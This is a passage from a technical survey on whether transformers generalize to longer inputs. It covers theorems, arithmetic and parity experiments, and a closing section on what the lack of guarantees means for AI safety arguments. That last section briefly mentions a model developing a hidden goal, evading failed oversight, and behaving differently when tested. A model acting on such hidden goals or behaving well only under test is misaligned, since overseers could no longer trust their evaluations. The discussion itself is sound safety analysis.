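Now suppose the learner sees only N strings, drawn uniformly from all strings of at most K symbols over an alphabet of s symbols. While the comparison is open, at least one of the s symbols changes the automaton's state, so each random symbol has probability at least 1/s of changing it. After C changes the comparison must be settled, either in disagreement or in permanent agreement, so most sufficiently long random strings settle it.

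The joint theorem of Henry and colleagues requires

N ≥ (1/ε)(B ln|F| + 3 ln(2/δ)) and

K ≥ s(C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C ln(1/ε))).

Here F is the finite set of numbers that the transformers can use, and δ is below 1/5. For Guess and Check, the learner that samples random weights until they fit, B depends mainly on the product of the student's and teacher's widths. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student then differs from the teacher on less than a fraction 3ε of the strings of at most M symbols, for every M ≥ K. A second version covers any student that fits the whole sample, regardless of how training found it, but its B is roughly the student's total number of weights.

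The first condition is an ordinary PAC bound, which keeps the error below ε on the training distribution. At least half of the strings in that distribution have exactly K symbols, so the error among those is below 2ε. The second condition ensures that at most a share ε of these K-symbol strings leave it undecided whether the hypothesis and the target will agree when the string is extended. Even if they disagreed on all of those extended strings, the total error would stay below 3ε.

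With two symbols, C = 15 and ε = 0.01, K must be at least 65. If the bracket in the first condition is 1,000, 100,000 strings are enough for an error below 3 percent at every length from 65 upward. The remaining errors may still be systematic. For instance, about 0.8 percent of long random strings start with seven *a*'s, and the student could be wrong on all of them without violating the guarantee.

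### Fewer strings, but longer ones

A second theorem bounds the error for any combination of N and K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every length M ≥ K is at most

(s/(s − 1)) · B_δ / (N · a(K)),

where B_δ is the bracket from the first condition. The quantity a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. It is a lower bound on the share of K-symbol strings that settle the comparison, and the other strings may contain no useful information about longer inputs.

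For two symbols, C = 15 and B_δ = 1,000, an error of at most 1 percent requires:

| Maximum training length K | a(K) | Strings that suffice | Total symbols, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.000031 | 6.6 billion | 98 billion |
| 20 | 0.021 | 9.7 million | 193 million |
| 30 | 0.57 | 350,000 | 10.5 million |
| 40 | 0.96 | 208,000 | 8.3 million |
| 60 | 0.99998 | 200,000 | 12 million |

At K = 15, every one of the 15 symbols must change the automaton's state, and the guaranteed probability of this is only 2^(−15). Doubling the length to 30 raises the guaranteed probability to about 0.57 and cuts the required number of strings by a factor of about 18,750. Beyond about 40 symbols, lengthening the strings increases the total number of symbols required. Below 15, a(K) is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of strings. This fits the observation of Yang and colleagues that the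 number of training examples often does not determine whether a model generalizes to longer inputs.

Henry and colleagues also construct rules and input distributions for which the expected error on long inputs is at least B/(8N · a(K)), for a suitable B, so the penalty for short strings is not just a product of the proof.

They tested the predicted pattern on ordinary 32-bit transformers trained by gradient descent, with three families of tasks:

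- detecting whether at least k alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s have occurred, for k from 4 to 7;
- detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred, for alphabets of 10 to 20 letters;
- listing which symbols have so far followed the current one, for alphabets of 5 to 8 symbols.

They trained each configuration with ten random seeds and kept only the networks that fitted their training data perfectly. To study the trade-off, they tested on strings five times the training length and marked the combinations of N and K that reached 75 percent accuracy. Longer training strings substantially reduced the number of examples needed. Tasks that require a larger teacher needed more and longer training strings.

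The alphabet task shows why length matters so much. If the letters are uniformly random, a string of 15 symbols has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing every letter of a 15-letter alphabet, and it takes about 50 symbols on average for all the letters to appear. Almost any learner would do badly without positive examples, so the experiments support the general trade-off but are weak evidence for this particular formula.

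### How large C is for a real transformer

The formula for C takes the smaller of two bounds. One is the binomial coefficient "rL + s choose s", where L is the student's number of layers, s is the number of symbols, and r is how many copies of any positive number must be added together to guarantee overflow. With two layers and two symbols, this bound equals 15 only if r is 2, its lowest possible value, which means that adding any positive number to itself gives infinity.

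In standard 16-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^(−8) and the largest is about 65,500, so r is about 10^12. For a twelve-layer transformer with a vocabulary of only two symbols, C is about 10^26. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the other bound is smaller. It grows exponentially with the width of each attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer). For a network with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, it is about 10^328, which is longer than any string a training set could contain.

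Henry and colleagues present their results as predictions about rates, not as usable numbers, and suggest that strongly quantized training might lower the numbers. They also prove that any such limit on the number of state changes must grow at least linearly with the number of layers and with |F|. But these limits are worst cases over all students and teachers of a given size, and a particular student and teacher may differ on much shorter strings.

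Adding positional information makes the bound worse. Henry and colleagues model this information with attention heads that attend only to the last W positions. With two layers and W = 4, the relevant bound on C is nine times larger, and the guaranteed chance that a symbol moves the comparison forward drops from 1/2 to 1/512.

### Architectures that fix the contribution of each token

Another way to exclude rules that change at longer lengths is to restrict the architecture. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* proves that this works for several architectures. The simplest, called a deep set, computes a contribution from each token, adds the contributions and passes a weighted version of the total through an invertible function. The theorem for deep sets assumes that the true rule has this form, that every possible token value occurs in training, and that the learned rule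 has zero expected error on the training distribution.

Suppose all training strings have ten tokens. Since the final function is invertible, the learned and true totals must match on the training strings. Changing one token must change both totals by the same amount, so the learned and true contributions of a token can differ only by a constant. The totals for ten tokens then differ by ten times this constant, and since they match, the constant must be zero. The learned and true contributions are therefore identical, so the totals match for any number of tokens.

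The paper extends this approach to a one-layer transformer whose attention has no softmax, the step that usually makes attention weights add up to 1. This extension requires every pair of token values to occur in training. The paper also covers some recurrent networks whose weight matrices are square and invertible. In the experiments, networks trained on sequences of up to ten tokens, with labels from random networks of the same architecture, had a squared error between about 10^(−4) and 10^(−7) at all tested lengths. When the true rule lay outside the learner's class, the networks did not generalize to longer sequences.

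The main weakness is the assumption of zero expected error, which amounts to assuming unlimited training data. If each learned contribution were off by 0.001, the total would be off by 0.01 for ten tokens but by 1 for a thousand. The restriction on the architecture is also essential, because with no limit on the functions inside a deep set, the class would include rules that change after ten tokens.

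### Replacing a long string with a short one

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) allow small errors from the start. They study idealized transformers with unlimited context, in which positional information either repeats periodically or depends on the distance to nearby tokens. For any long string, they construct a shorter one on which the learned and true transformers each produce nearly the same output as they do on the long string. If the two transformers agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one.

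A simple case is a transformer that outputs the share of 1s in a string. If 374,200 of a million symbols are 1s, the output is 0.3742. A string of 100 symbols, 37 of which are 1s, gives 0.37, a difference of only 0.0042. With two layers, the short string must also preserve how the shares change along the long string, so Izzo and colleagues build it from randomly chosen blocks of the long one.

For one layer, they prove that if two transformers agree to within ε on all strings up to length N, they agree to within a constant times ε on every string, where N is proportional to the larger of

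2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

The first term comes from rounding. In it, p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. With 16 bits, this term is 65,536 for γ = 1 and about 4.3 billion for γ = 0.5. In the second term, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the positional information, |Σ| is the number of symbols and τ is the range of the distance-based information. Halving ε multiplies the second term by four, and doubling the alphabet multiplies it by 64. For two layers, the sufficient length can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

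These bounds require small errors on every short string, not just most. For one layer, Izzo and colleagues also give a version for average error, which assumes that the symbols at each position are independent and that their frequencies have the same distribution at every length. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no training length would be enough if short strings contained only some of the symbols and long strings only the others. The average-error version also has a weaker guarantee, with an error of about √ε instead of about ε, and neither version gives the number of training strings needed.

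In experiments with one- and two-layer transformers, the test loss levelled off as the test strings grew longer. The plateau was lower after training on longer strings and higher for harder tasks. These trends match the direction the theory predicts, but the experiments did not test its exponents.

### Answers that depend on few tokens

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) makes its main assumption about the task. Each answer depends on the same number of tokens, k, at every input length, and all other tokens are independent random background. This resembles Aaronson and colleagues' theorem about rules with few relevant features, except that the relevant tokens may be in different places in different strings.

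The theorem also assumes that the relevant tokens lie within a fixed distance of one another, that only their relative positions matter, and that their placement does not vary too sharply with length. The learner is an idealized attention head that scores groups of k tokens, and it minimizes its expected error on lengths from L/2 to L. Let opt be an upper limit, valid at every length, on the error of the best rule in the class. In a natural case, the error at a longer length M is then at most

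L² · M³ · opt.

If some rule in the class is perfect, opt and the error at length M are both 0. Otherwise the bound is usually vacuous. For L = 50 and M = 500, for example, it guarantees an error of at most 1 percent only if opt is below about 3 × 10^(−14). Golowich and colleagues did not try to optimize this factor. They also show that removing any one of their main assumptions can make length generalization fail.

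Ordinary parity does not satisfy the assumption, because its answer depends on every input symbol. The task does satisfy it if the model writes down the running parity after each symbol, because each new entry then depends only on the previous entry and one input symbol. Those two tokens may be far apart in the text, but position coupling, which gives related tokens the same position number, removes the theory's requirement that they be close together.

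Golowich and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of a few marked bits in strings of 20 to 50 tokens. When training included up to eight marked bits, accuracy was nearly perfect on strings of up to 500 tokens. But with more marked bits than in training, accuracy fell quickly even at the training lengths. The number of relevant tokens therefore mattered more here than the length of the string.

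Golowich and colleagues also found signs of sparsity in ordinary English text. A model trained on 64-token passages, with position numbers spread out to cover 128, had a perplexity of 17.59 at 64 tokens and 14.74 at 128. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among, so lower is better.) A model trained on 128-token passages reached 14.49. Most of the benefit of the extra context remained when the first model had access to only the five most influential of the earlier tokens. The theory requires the other tokens to be independent noise, which they acknowledge is untrue of English.

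### Comparing steps instead of strings

A long string may consist entirely of steps that are common in short ones. In *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*, Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022) apply this idea to rules that a finite automaton can compute. They compare a learner that sees only strings and their labels with one that also sees the automaton's state after each symbol.

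Suppose all strings have length T, the automaton has |S| states, and the probabilities of the next symbol in any state change by at most ε between training and testing. Dan and colleagues prove that the first learner's error increases by at most 2T|S|^(T+1)ε. For the second learner, whose training error is the sum of its errors at the individual steps, they prove that the increase is at most 2T²ε. With two states, T = 20 and ε = 0.0001, these bounds are about 8,400 and 0.08.

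This contrast overstates the advantage of the second learner, because the first bound is far looser than necessary. If we switch from training to test probabilities one position at a time, each switch changes the distribution of strings by at most ε, so the total change is at most Tε. In the example this is 0.002, which is smaller than either bound. Both theorems also keep T fixed, so they do not directly cover longer strings.

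A stronger reason to compare steps is that the same few steps occur at every length. The parity automaton has two states and two symbols, so it has only four transitions, and short strings use all of them. A learner that gets these four transitions right, and knows which state means "odd", computes parity correctly at every length. The weight ratio is 0 for whole strings but can be well above 0 for transitions. The drawback is that someone who knows the automaton has to label its states.

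Dan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to decide whether the number of 0s in a string is a multiple of 3, 4 or 5. They then changed the symbol probabilities for the positive test strings, which also made those strings longer on average. Networks trained only on labels scored 66.1, 64.6 and 65.2 percent, while networks that also learned to predict the automaton's states scored 98.7, 97.6 and 93.0 percent. The negative test strings came from the training distribution, on which both kinds of network were always right, so the networks trained only on labels must have misclassified about 70 percent of the positive ones. The theorem does not strictly apply to these results, because the state labels were available only during training and nothing forced the networks to use them as an explicit automaton.

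### What replaces the matching distribution

Each guarantee replaces the assumption of a single distribution with a different assumption, and engineers can check some of these more easily than others:

| Source | What replaces matching distributions | What engineers can check for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | A finite class, uniformly random strings and training lengths above C; a small teacher reduces the sample | The model's size and the data, but the teacher's size only if they know the true rule |
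| *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* | A restricted architecture that contains the true rule, and training data with all token values | The architecture and the data, but not that the true rule fits the architecture |
| Izzo and colleagues | One or two layers with limited weights and clear gaps between scores | The model's weights and gaps, but those of the true rule only if they know it |
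| Golowich and colleagues | A fixed number of relevant tokens against a random background | Roughly how many tokens the model uses, by hiding some of them |
| Dan and colleagues | Small changes in the probabilities of an automaton's steps | The probabilities of the steps, if they know the automaton |

Most of these checks require some knowledge of the true rule. Engineers can write down the rule and construct a teacher for a formal task such as detecting all the letters of an alphabet, but nobody can do this for ordinary language. For ordinary language, a successful check of the trained model would therefore still leave half of the assumptions untested.

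The theorems are consistent with the impossibility results for domain adaptation, which rely on two possible worlds with the same training data but different test answers. The theorems' assumptions exclude one of these worlds. For example, a fixed-precision transformer large enough to count to 21 can represent both the rule "the string contains a *b*" and a version that reverses its answer on strings of more than 20 symbols. The two rules first disagree at length 21, so C must be at least 21 for any class that contains both, and the theorem gives no guarantee when the training strings have at most 20 symbols.

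Henry and colleagues' bound does not conflict with Yang and colleagues' theorem on uncomputable lengths either, because fixed-precision transformers cannot compare counts of unlimited size. For the same reason, they cannot compute rules such as "most symbols are 1s".

Golowich and colleagues assume a random background, and Henry and colleagues average over random strings. So neither guarantee covers a user who keeps submitting the same unusual long input.

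## What trained transformers do on longer inputs

Engineers can test a network on some long inputs even when they cannot prove that it will handle them all. Addition and parity are convenient test tasks because a short program can compute the correct answer at any length. In such tests, transformers that were equally accurate at the training lengths have behaved very differently on longer inputs.

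### Early results on addition and parity

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, fine-tuned T5, a family of transformers already trained on ordinary text, to add numbers. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data.) They wrote a power of ten after each digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". The test numbers had up to 60 digits, and about 90 percent of them had exactly 60:

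| Weights in the model | Trained on up to 60 digits | Trained on up to 50 digits | Trained on up to 50 digits, answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 220 million | 100.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| 770 million | 99.9% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 100.0% | 98.8% | 97.4% |

Models of every size tested could add 60-digit numbers after training on numbers of that length. When the training numbers had at most 50 digits, accuracy on 60-digit numbers ranged from almost zero to nearly perfect across models, and the model with 770 million weights did worse than the one with 220 million. After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, even the largest model got no 20-digit sums right.

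More data of the same kind did not help either. A model trained on sums of up to 30 digits got 20 to 50 percent of 60-digit sums right, whether it had seen 100,000 examples or 10 million. Yang and colleagues remark that scaling laws, which predict a language model's loss from its size and data, do not predict length generalization.

One kind of mistake was very regular. A model trained on 30 digits would write the powers of ten correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, skip the next ten digits, and then continue correctly from 10e27 to 10e0.

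Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found similar failures on parity. They fine-tuned LaMDA models with 244 million to 64 billion weights on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on 3 to 40 bits. Model size made little difference to accuracy on the longer strings.

In another experiment, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. Training strings had 10 to 20 of them. Accuracy was 100 percent in that range and, on average, near chance outside it. Since the length never changed, unfamiliar positions cannot explain the failure. The researchers infer that instead of updating a running parity, the models counted the 1s and learned an answer for each count seen in training, which left them without an answer for a count such as 25.

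### Runs that differ only in their random choices

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a transformer with 25 million weights on 30 million sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. They trained it ten times on the same examples in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. All ten networks reached a training loss close to zero and got every new test sum right at the training lengths. On 100-digit sums, the best network got more than 98 percent right, but the others varied widely, and two had accuracy near zero.

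They also trained models with each combination of three sets of starting weights and five orders of the training examples. Accuracy on long sums often changed when only the order changed, although some sets of starting weights led to high accuracy with almost any order.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment on a larger scale in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, training 200 networks of each size on sums of up to 35 digits and testing them on sums of 40 digits. At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters: networks that got most of the longer sums right and networks that got most of them wrong. A measure based on the probability the network gave to each correct digit showed the same clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring had not caused them.

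Networks with one layer always failed on 40 digits, despite perfect accuracy at the training lengths. With three or more layers, some runs succeeded, and the share that did rose gradually with network size. Researchers who train only one network of each size may therefore see a sudden jump in ability, even though the odds of success rise gradually.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports a similar instability when training includes longer inputs only for related tasks. Its networks trained on full addition with up to 16 digits and on two simpler tasks, addition without carrying and finding only the carries, with up to 32 digits. Accuracy on full sums of 17 to 32 digits varied greatly among five runs with identical data. It stayed low beyond 32 digits, which no task had covered.

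These results are direct evidence that the training data do not determine what a network does on longer inputs. The ten runs by Zhou, Alon and colleagues used the same data, architecture and training procedure. If the data had determined the answers to 100-digit sums, all ten networks would have given the same answers. Several rules fitted the data, and the starting weights determined which one training found. The learner's inductive bias is therefore best described here as a probability for each rule, and the share of successful runs estimates the probability of finding one that works on longer inputs.

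The ten networks may already have differed slightly on short sums, but any such differences were too small to matter for a PAC guarantee. If a network gets all 1,000 test sums of a given length right, its error rate at that length is at most 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. All ten could pass such a test, and it would not distinguish the best from the worst.

The training data still affect the odds of length generalization. Networks trained on up to 40 digits could reach 100, while those trained on up to 30 reached only 45 and those trained on up to 10 got no further than 10.

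Zhao and colleagues also studied a case where the competing rules are known in advance. They trained 80 small language models of each size to turn English statements into questions, using only examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules differ, following the grammatical rule gives a score of 100 percent and following the word-order rule gives 0. Most of the six-layer models scored 100 percent, and some scored 0.

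### Tasks with short transformer programs

When several rules fit the training data, a theory of length generalization has to specify which ones training is more likely to produce. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers tend to find short programs in RASP-L, a language related to C-RASP and suited to the transformer architecture. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and there are no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programs can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but they cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a string.

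Their *RASP-L conjecture* states that a transformer that has fully learned its training distribution is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can compute the true rule at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program can express it.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails on longer inputs.

The third condition excludes a parity-style switch only if the switched program is longer. It also explains why training on inputs of many lengths matters. In the counting task, where the network lists all the numbers between two given numbers, networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all.

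Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested four tasks for which they could write short programs and three for which they could not:

| Task | Short program known | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | near-perfect at 100 after training on up to 50 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | yes | median accuracy of 50% at 60 after training on up to 10 |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | yes | perfect at 50 after training on up to 40 |
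| Sorting | yes | strong at 50 after training on up to 35 |
| Copying a string of two repeated symbols | no | failed |
| Addition | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

Copying illustrates the prediction. If no symbol repeats, the network can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and write the one that follows it there. If the string contains only a's and b's, this method finds many matches, so the network has to keep track of its exact position in the string, which RASP-L does not allow.

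Seven tasks are a small sample, and failing to find a short program for a task does not prove that none exists. Experiments that changed a task to shorten its program give the conjecture better support. After such changes, described below, transformers began to generalize to longer inputs on both parity and addition. But Zhou, Bradley and colleagues claim only a tendency, and do not expect perfect accuracy at every length.

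*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that the existence of a short program does not mean that training will easily find it. Its reasoning is that a small transformer might learn such a program by chance, but a large one with random starting weights probably mixes many computations together.

### From the conjecture to a theorem

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each n, the learner is given the correct answers for all inputs of up to n/2 symbols. Among the transformers that fit them, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score counts layers, attention heads and bits of precision, and it penalizes large weights and attention between distant positions.

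For rules whose only use of position is to refer to nearby positions or to regularly repeating patterns, such as every second position, the learner's transformers are correct on all inputs of up to n symbols once n is large enough. As in Gold's proof of identification in the limit, the data only have to eliminate finitely many wrong candidates, here because the score is bounded. The theorem does not give the length at which all of them have been eliminated.

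All C-RASP programs with these two uses of position meet the condition, but copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers do not. Huang and colleagues split an input in half and prove that, under their restrictions, the second half can receive at most an amount of information proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, whereas copying a string requires all the information in the first half. The theorem doesn't guarantee success on such tasks, but it doesn't strictly rule it out.

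The theory's results for very simple rules are sometimes surprising. Deciding whether a string of a's has even length has a suitable program, because the last position gives the answer. Neither the parity of the 1s in a mixed string nor the rule "the last symbol other than *e* is a *b*" has one, although a two-state automaton computes the latter rule. The smallest-automaton learner from the theory of exact learning would find that rule from strings at most two symbols long.

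Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks included eight algorithmic problems and 17 *regular languages* (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize). They had found suitable C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized to longer inputs on those 13 languages but not on the other four, which include the two-state rule about *b* and *e*.

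The agreement is impressive, but the researchers chose training settings, such as network size, based on how well they worked on inputs of up to 100 symbols. The results therefore show that some setting succeeds on the 13 languages, but they don't show that an engineer who saw only strings of up to 50 symbols would have chosen it.

### A test of seven theories

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. They trained small networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task, they trained 135 networks, covering three sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random seeds, and they counted the task as solved if any single network reached 90 percent accuracy (adjusted for guessing) at every test size. They also gave the tasks to five large pretrained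 language models. Some of the results:

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Best small network, up to size 256 | Best pretrained model, size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are any (or all) of the bits 1? | success | success | success |
| Are most of the bits 1? | success | success | failure |
| Parity | failure | failure | failure |
| Binary addition | failure | failure | failure |
| Balanced brackets, limited nesting | success | failure | failure |
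| Balanced brackets of one type, unlimited nesting | success | success | failure |
| One lookup of an earlier symbol | failure | success | failure |
| Two or three lookups in a row | failure | failure | failure |
| Does a graph contain a given edge? | failure | failure | success |

C-RASP correctly predicted whether transformers would generalize to longer inputs on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory. Always predicting failure would have been correct on 10, so C-RASP's advantage over that baseline is modest.

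Its mistakes went in both directions. A C-RASP program exists for brackets with limited nesting, but none of the networks learned a version that extended to long strings, so a program's existence does not ensure that training finds it. The plain version of C-RASP used in this test was too weak for the single lookup because it only counts symbols and cannot attend to whichever symbol a query specifies. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for some lookup tasks, C-RASP programs must grow exponentially with the size of the query, while a single attention head needs to grow only in proportion to it. Huang and colleagues' extended version can express some lookups.

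On parity, the small networks could not fit even their training data, so they failed before length generalization could be tested. One explanation from earlier work is that flipping any single bit changes the parity, which makes good weight settings very isolated and hard for training to reach. The fine-tuned LaMDA models, by contrast, learned parity at the training lengths but failed at other lengths.

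### Why positions, formats and written steps matter

A transformer must represent the order of its input, and many failures on longer inputs come from how it does this. If the network learns a separate vector for each position, training on short inputs leaves the vectors for later positions untrained. One remedy is to place short inputs at random points in a longer window, so that training covers every position. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) found that this improved accuracy on longer inputs but did not make it perfect, and that removing position encodings had a similar effect.

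Zhou, Alon and colleagues got their best results with FIRE, an encoding that adjusts the attention from position i to an earlier position j by a learned function of

log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(L, i) + 1),

where c and L are learned numbers. This fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a longer input does not feed the learned function ever larger values. They combined FIRE with random position numbers, which training draws in increasing order from a range larger than any test length. The best of ten FIRE networks was nearly perfect at 100 digits, while the best networks with three alternatives (one of them without any position encoding) deteriorated beyond about 60. Random position numbers helped FIRE but made another encoding worse. Altabaa and colleagues likewise found that different tasks needed different encodings.

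Addition also requires the network to find the two digits in each column. Networks trained on 10-digit sums often added digits next to the correct ones when given 11-digit sums. *Index hints* solve this by labelling the columns. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and the network only has to match the letters. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used an ordered list of 102 labels and started each training example's labels at a random place in the list. Short sums therefore exposed the network to all the labels it would need for 100-digit sums. This method requires choosing the maximum length of the test inputs in advance.

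Writing the answer backwards, from the units up, lets the network calculate each digit from two input digits and the previous carry. Short sums contain all 200 possible combinations of two digits and a carry. As with Dan and colleagues' automata, a new long sum therefore consists of steps that also occur in short ones.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested this explanation with sums in which a carry runs through every column, such as 381 + 619. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits with index hints and backwards answers solved 50-digit sums of this kind perfectly. None did when answers were in the ordinary order, though they could handle random 50-digit sums, where carries rarely run far. Training on examples with carries of all lengths also fixed this problem, which suggests that the length of the carry was as much an obstacle as the number of digits.

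Backwards answers had the opposite effect on Nogueira and colleagues' smaller models. The researchers suspected that a model writing backwards tends to stop at the longest answer length in its training data, whereas the first power of ten that a model writes forwards fixes the full length. The skipped digits suggest that stopping too early was not the only problem. The two groups also used different encodings and hints, so their results do not show that either order is better in general. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that backwards answers and intermediate steps both reduced the number of examples needed, but concluded that its models had not learned arithmetic in full generality.

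A *scratchpad* is space where the model writes intermediate results, such as the running parity, before its answer. With one, the network doesn't have to fit a long calculation into a fixed number of layers, but it still has to find the right bit for each step. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to use a scratchpad for parity and found that on longer strings even the first few entries were often wrong. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues added index hints to the scratchpad, and most of their networks then generalized perfectly to 50 bits after training on more than 35 bits.

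A scratchpad can also make a task harder. For finding the most frequent symbol, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues designed a scratchpad that looks natural to people but has no short RASP-L program. As they predicted, it reduced accuracy on longer inputs.

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trains transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. This lets them perform extra steps of computation without writing those steps out. They generalized to longer inputs better than the paper's baselines on parity, copying and addition.

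### Large pretrained models

Anil and colleagues found that large language models did much better on longer problems when the prompt included a few examples with the steps written out than after fine-tuning on such examples. Performance with these prompts improved with model size. On a version of parity about coin flips, a model with 128 billion weights that had been fine-tuned to learn from examples in its prompt made errors at a roughly constant rate per step, so its accuracy falls as the number of steps grows but does not collapse at a particular length.

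The pretrained models that Altabaa and colleagues tested in 2026 solved only two of 17 tasks at size 128. The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning because the theories concern a single pass through the network, and a transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle carry out any computation. The failures are therefore weak evidence of what the same models can do when they are allowed to reason.

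It is also unclear whether these tests measured length generalization. Developers of leading models generally do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included 128-bit parity problems. A model might succeed at that size because it trained on similar examples, or fail because it computes parity poorly at every size. Language models also commonly train on documents far longer than a 128-bit parity input, so they have been trained on the positions it occupies, even if the task is new at that length.

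Fine-tuning studies have a milder form of the same problem. Nogueira and colleagues knew that their addition examples stopped at 50 digits, but T5's earlier training text may have contained longer numbers. Training small networks from scratch avoids this uncertainty, but it is unclear how far the results apply to large models. To check a large model, testers would need its training data to be public, as it is for the Pythia models, and would have to search that data for longer instances of the task.

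### Does training favour simple algorithms?

Reizinger and colleagues argued in 2024 that models with equal test loss can extrapolate differently. Furman was more hopeful in 2026, arguing that training favours simple algorithms. If so, a network that fits short sums has probably learned the ordinary method of addition, which also works for long ones.

The two views are compatible, since a learner can have a strong preference that can't be seen from its loss. The repeated runs directly support Reizinger and colleagues' view, because networks with the same near-zero loss had very different accuracy on 100-digit sums.

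There is also good evidence that trained transformers have some preference for simplicity. They generalized to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP-L programs, and changes that shortened a task's program improved generalization, as Zhou, Bradley and colleagues predicted. Networks also learned the tasks with shorter programs faster. In the counting task, the researchers found signs that the trained networks were carrying out the expected algorithm. Huang and colleagues argue that standard random starting weights tend to keep attention between distant positions small, which would give ordinary training part of the preference built into their idealized learner.

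But the relevant kind of simplicity is specific to transformers. The two-state rule about *b* and *e* is one of the simplest possible automata, yet transformers fail to extend it. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also describe a setting where another popular measure, the degree of the polynomial that expresses a rule, predicts the wrong behaviour on new inputs. Goodman's point that simplicity depends on the language therefore matters in practice, because the choice of language affects which rules we expect transformers to extend. RASP-L is easier to justify than most languages because it follows the architecture, but its designers also restricted it to operations they expected transformers to learn.

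A preference for simple algorithms does not make any particular run reliable either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, larger networks succeeded more often at addition, but widening the networks sometimes lowered their average accuracy on a counting task. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that a network with 5 million weights reached 80 percent accuracy on 100-digit sums and outperformed one with 268 million. Researchers have to train a model many times to estimate its odds of success on a given task, which Zhao and colleagues note is prohibitively expensive for large models. Even if ten out of ten runs succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

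## What the missing guarantee means for AI safety arguments

Developers of a large model can rarely afford to train it many times, so their case for releasing it rests mostly on tests of the one model they have:

1. The model behaved well in testing.
2. The testing was extensive.
3. Therefore the model will behave well in use.

The conclusion also requires that the situations in use come from the same distribution as the test situations. If they do, and the tests are independent draws, a million tests without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in use is below 3 in a million. If the distributions differ, a million tests may give no bound on that rate, and more tests from the test distribution would not provide one.

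Retraining after a failed test weakens the argument only slightly when the test and deployment distributions match. Suppose the developers try up to 100 models, learn only whether each one passes, and release the first that does. By the union bound, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 to 7.6 in a million. On new kinds of input, the same procedure can be worthless. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers a statistician who draws rules uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data until one also passes a held-out test. On inputs outside both sets, that rule's answers are still uniformly random. Real training does not draw rules uniformly, so developers can learn more from a passed test, but only because of the learner's inductive bias.

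The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks researchers to work on such problems through its Alignment Project. Its *Learning Theory* agenda lists several ways a model that did well in training may later act unsafely. The inputs may change, an attacker may supply a worst-case prompt, the training reward may have been wrong, human oversight may fail, or the model may have developed a hidden goal.

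Use also differs from testing when users set longer tasks. Suppose testers stop every task after 100 steps, while users let the model work for 10,000. Errors accumulate over the extra steps, and testers can predict the increase if the error rate per step stays constant. But no test runs past step 100, so the tests cannot show whether the rate changes later. UK AISI notes that many toxic behaviours emerge only after long interaction with a user, and that safety guarantees from training are of little use if they no longer hold after a week of use.

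### Behaving well and behaving well while tested

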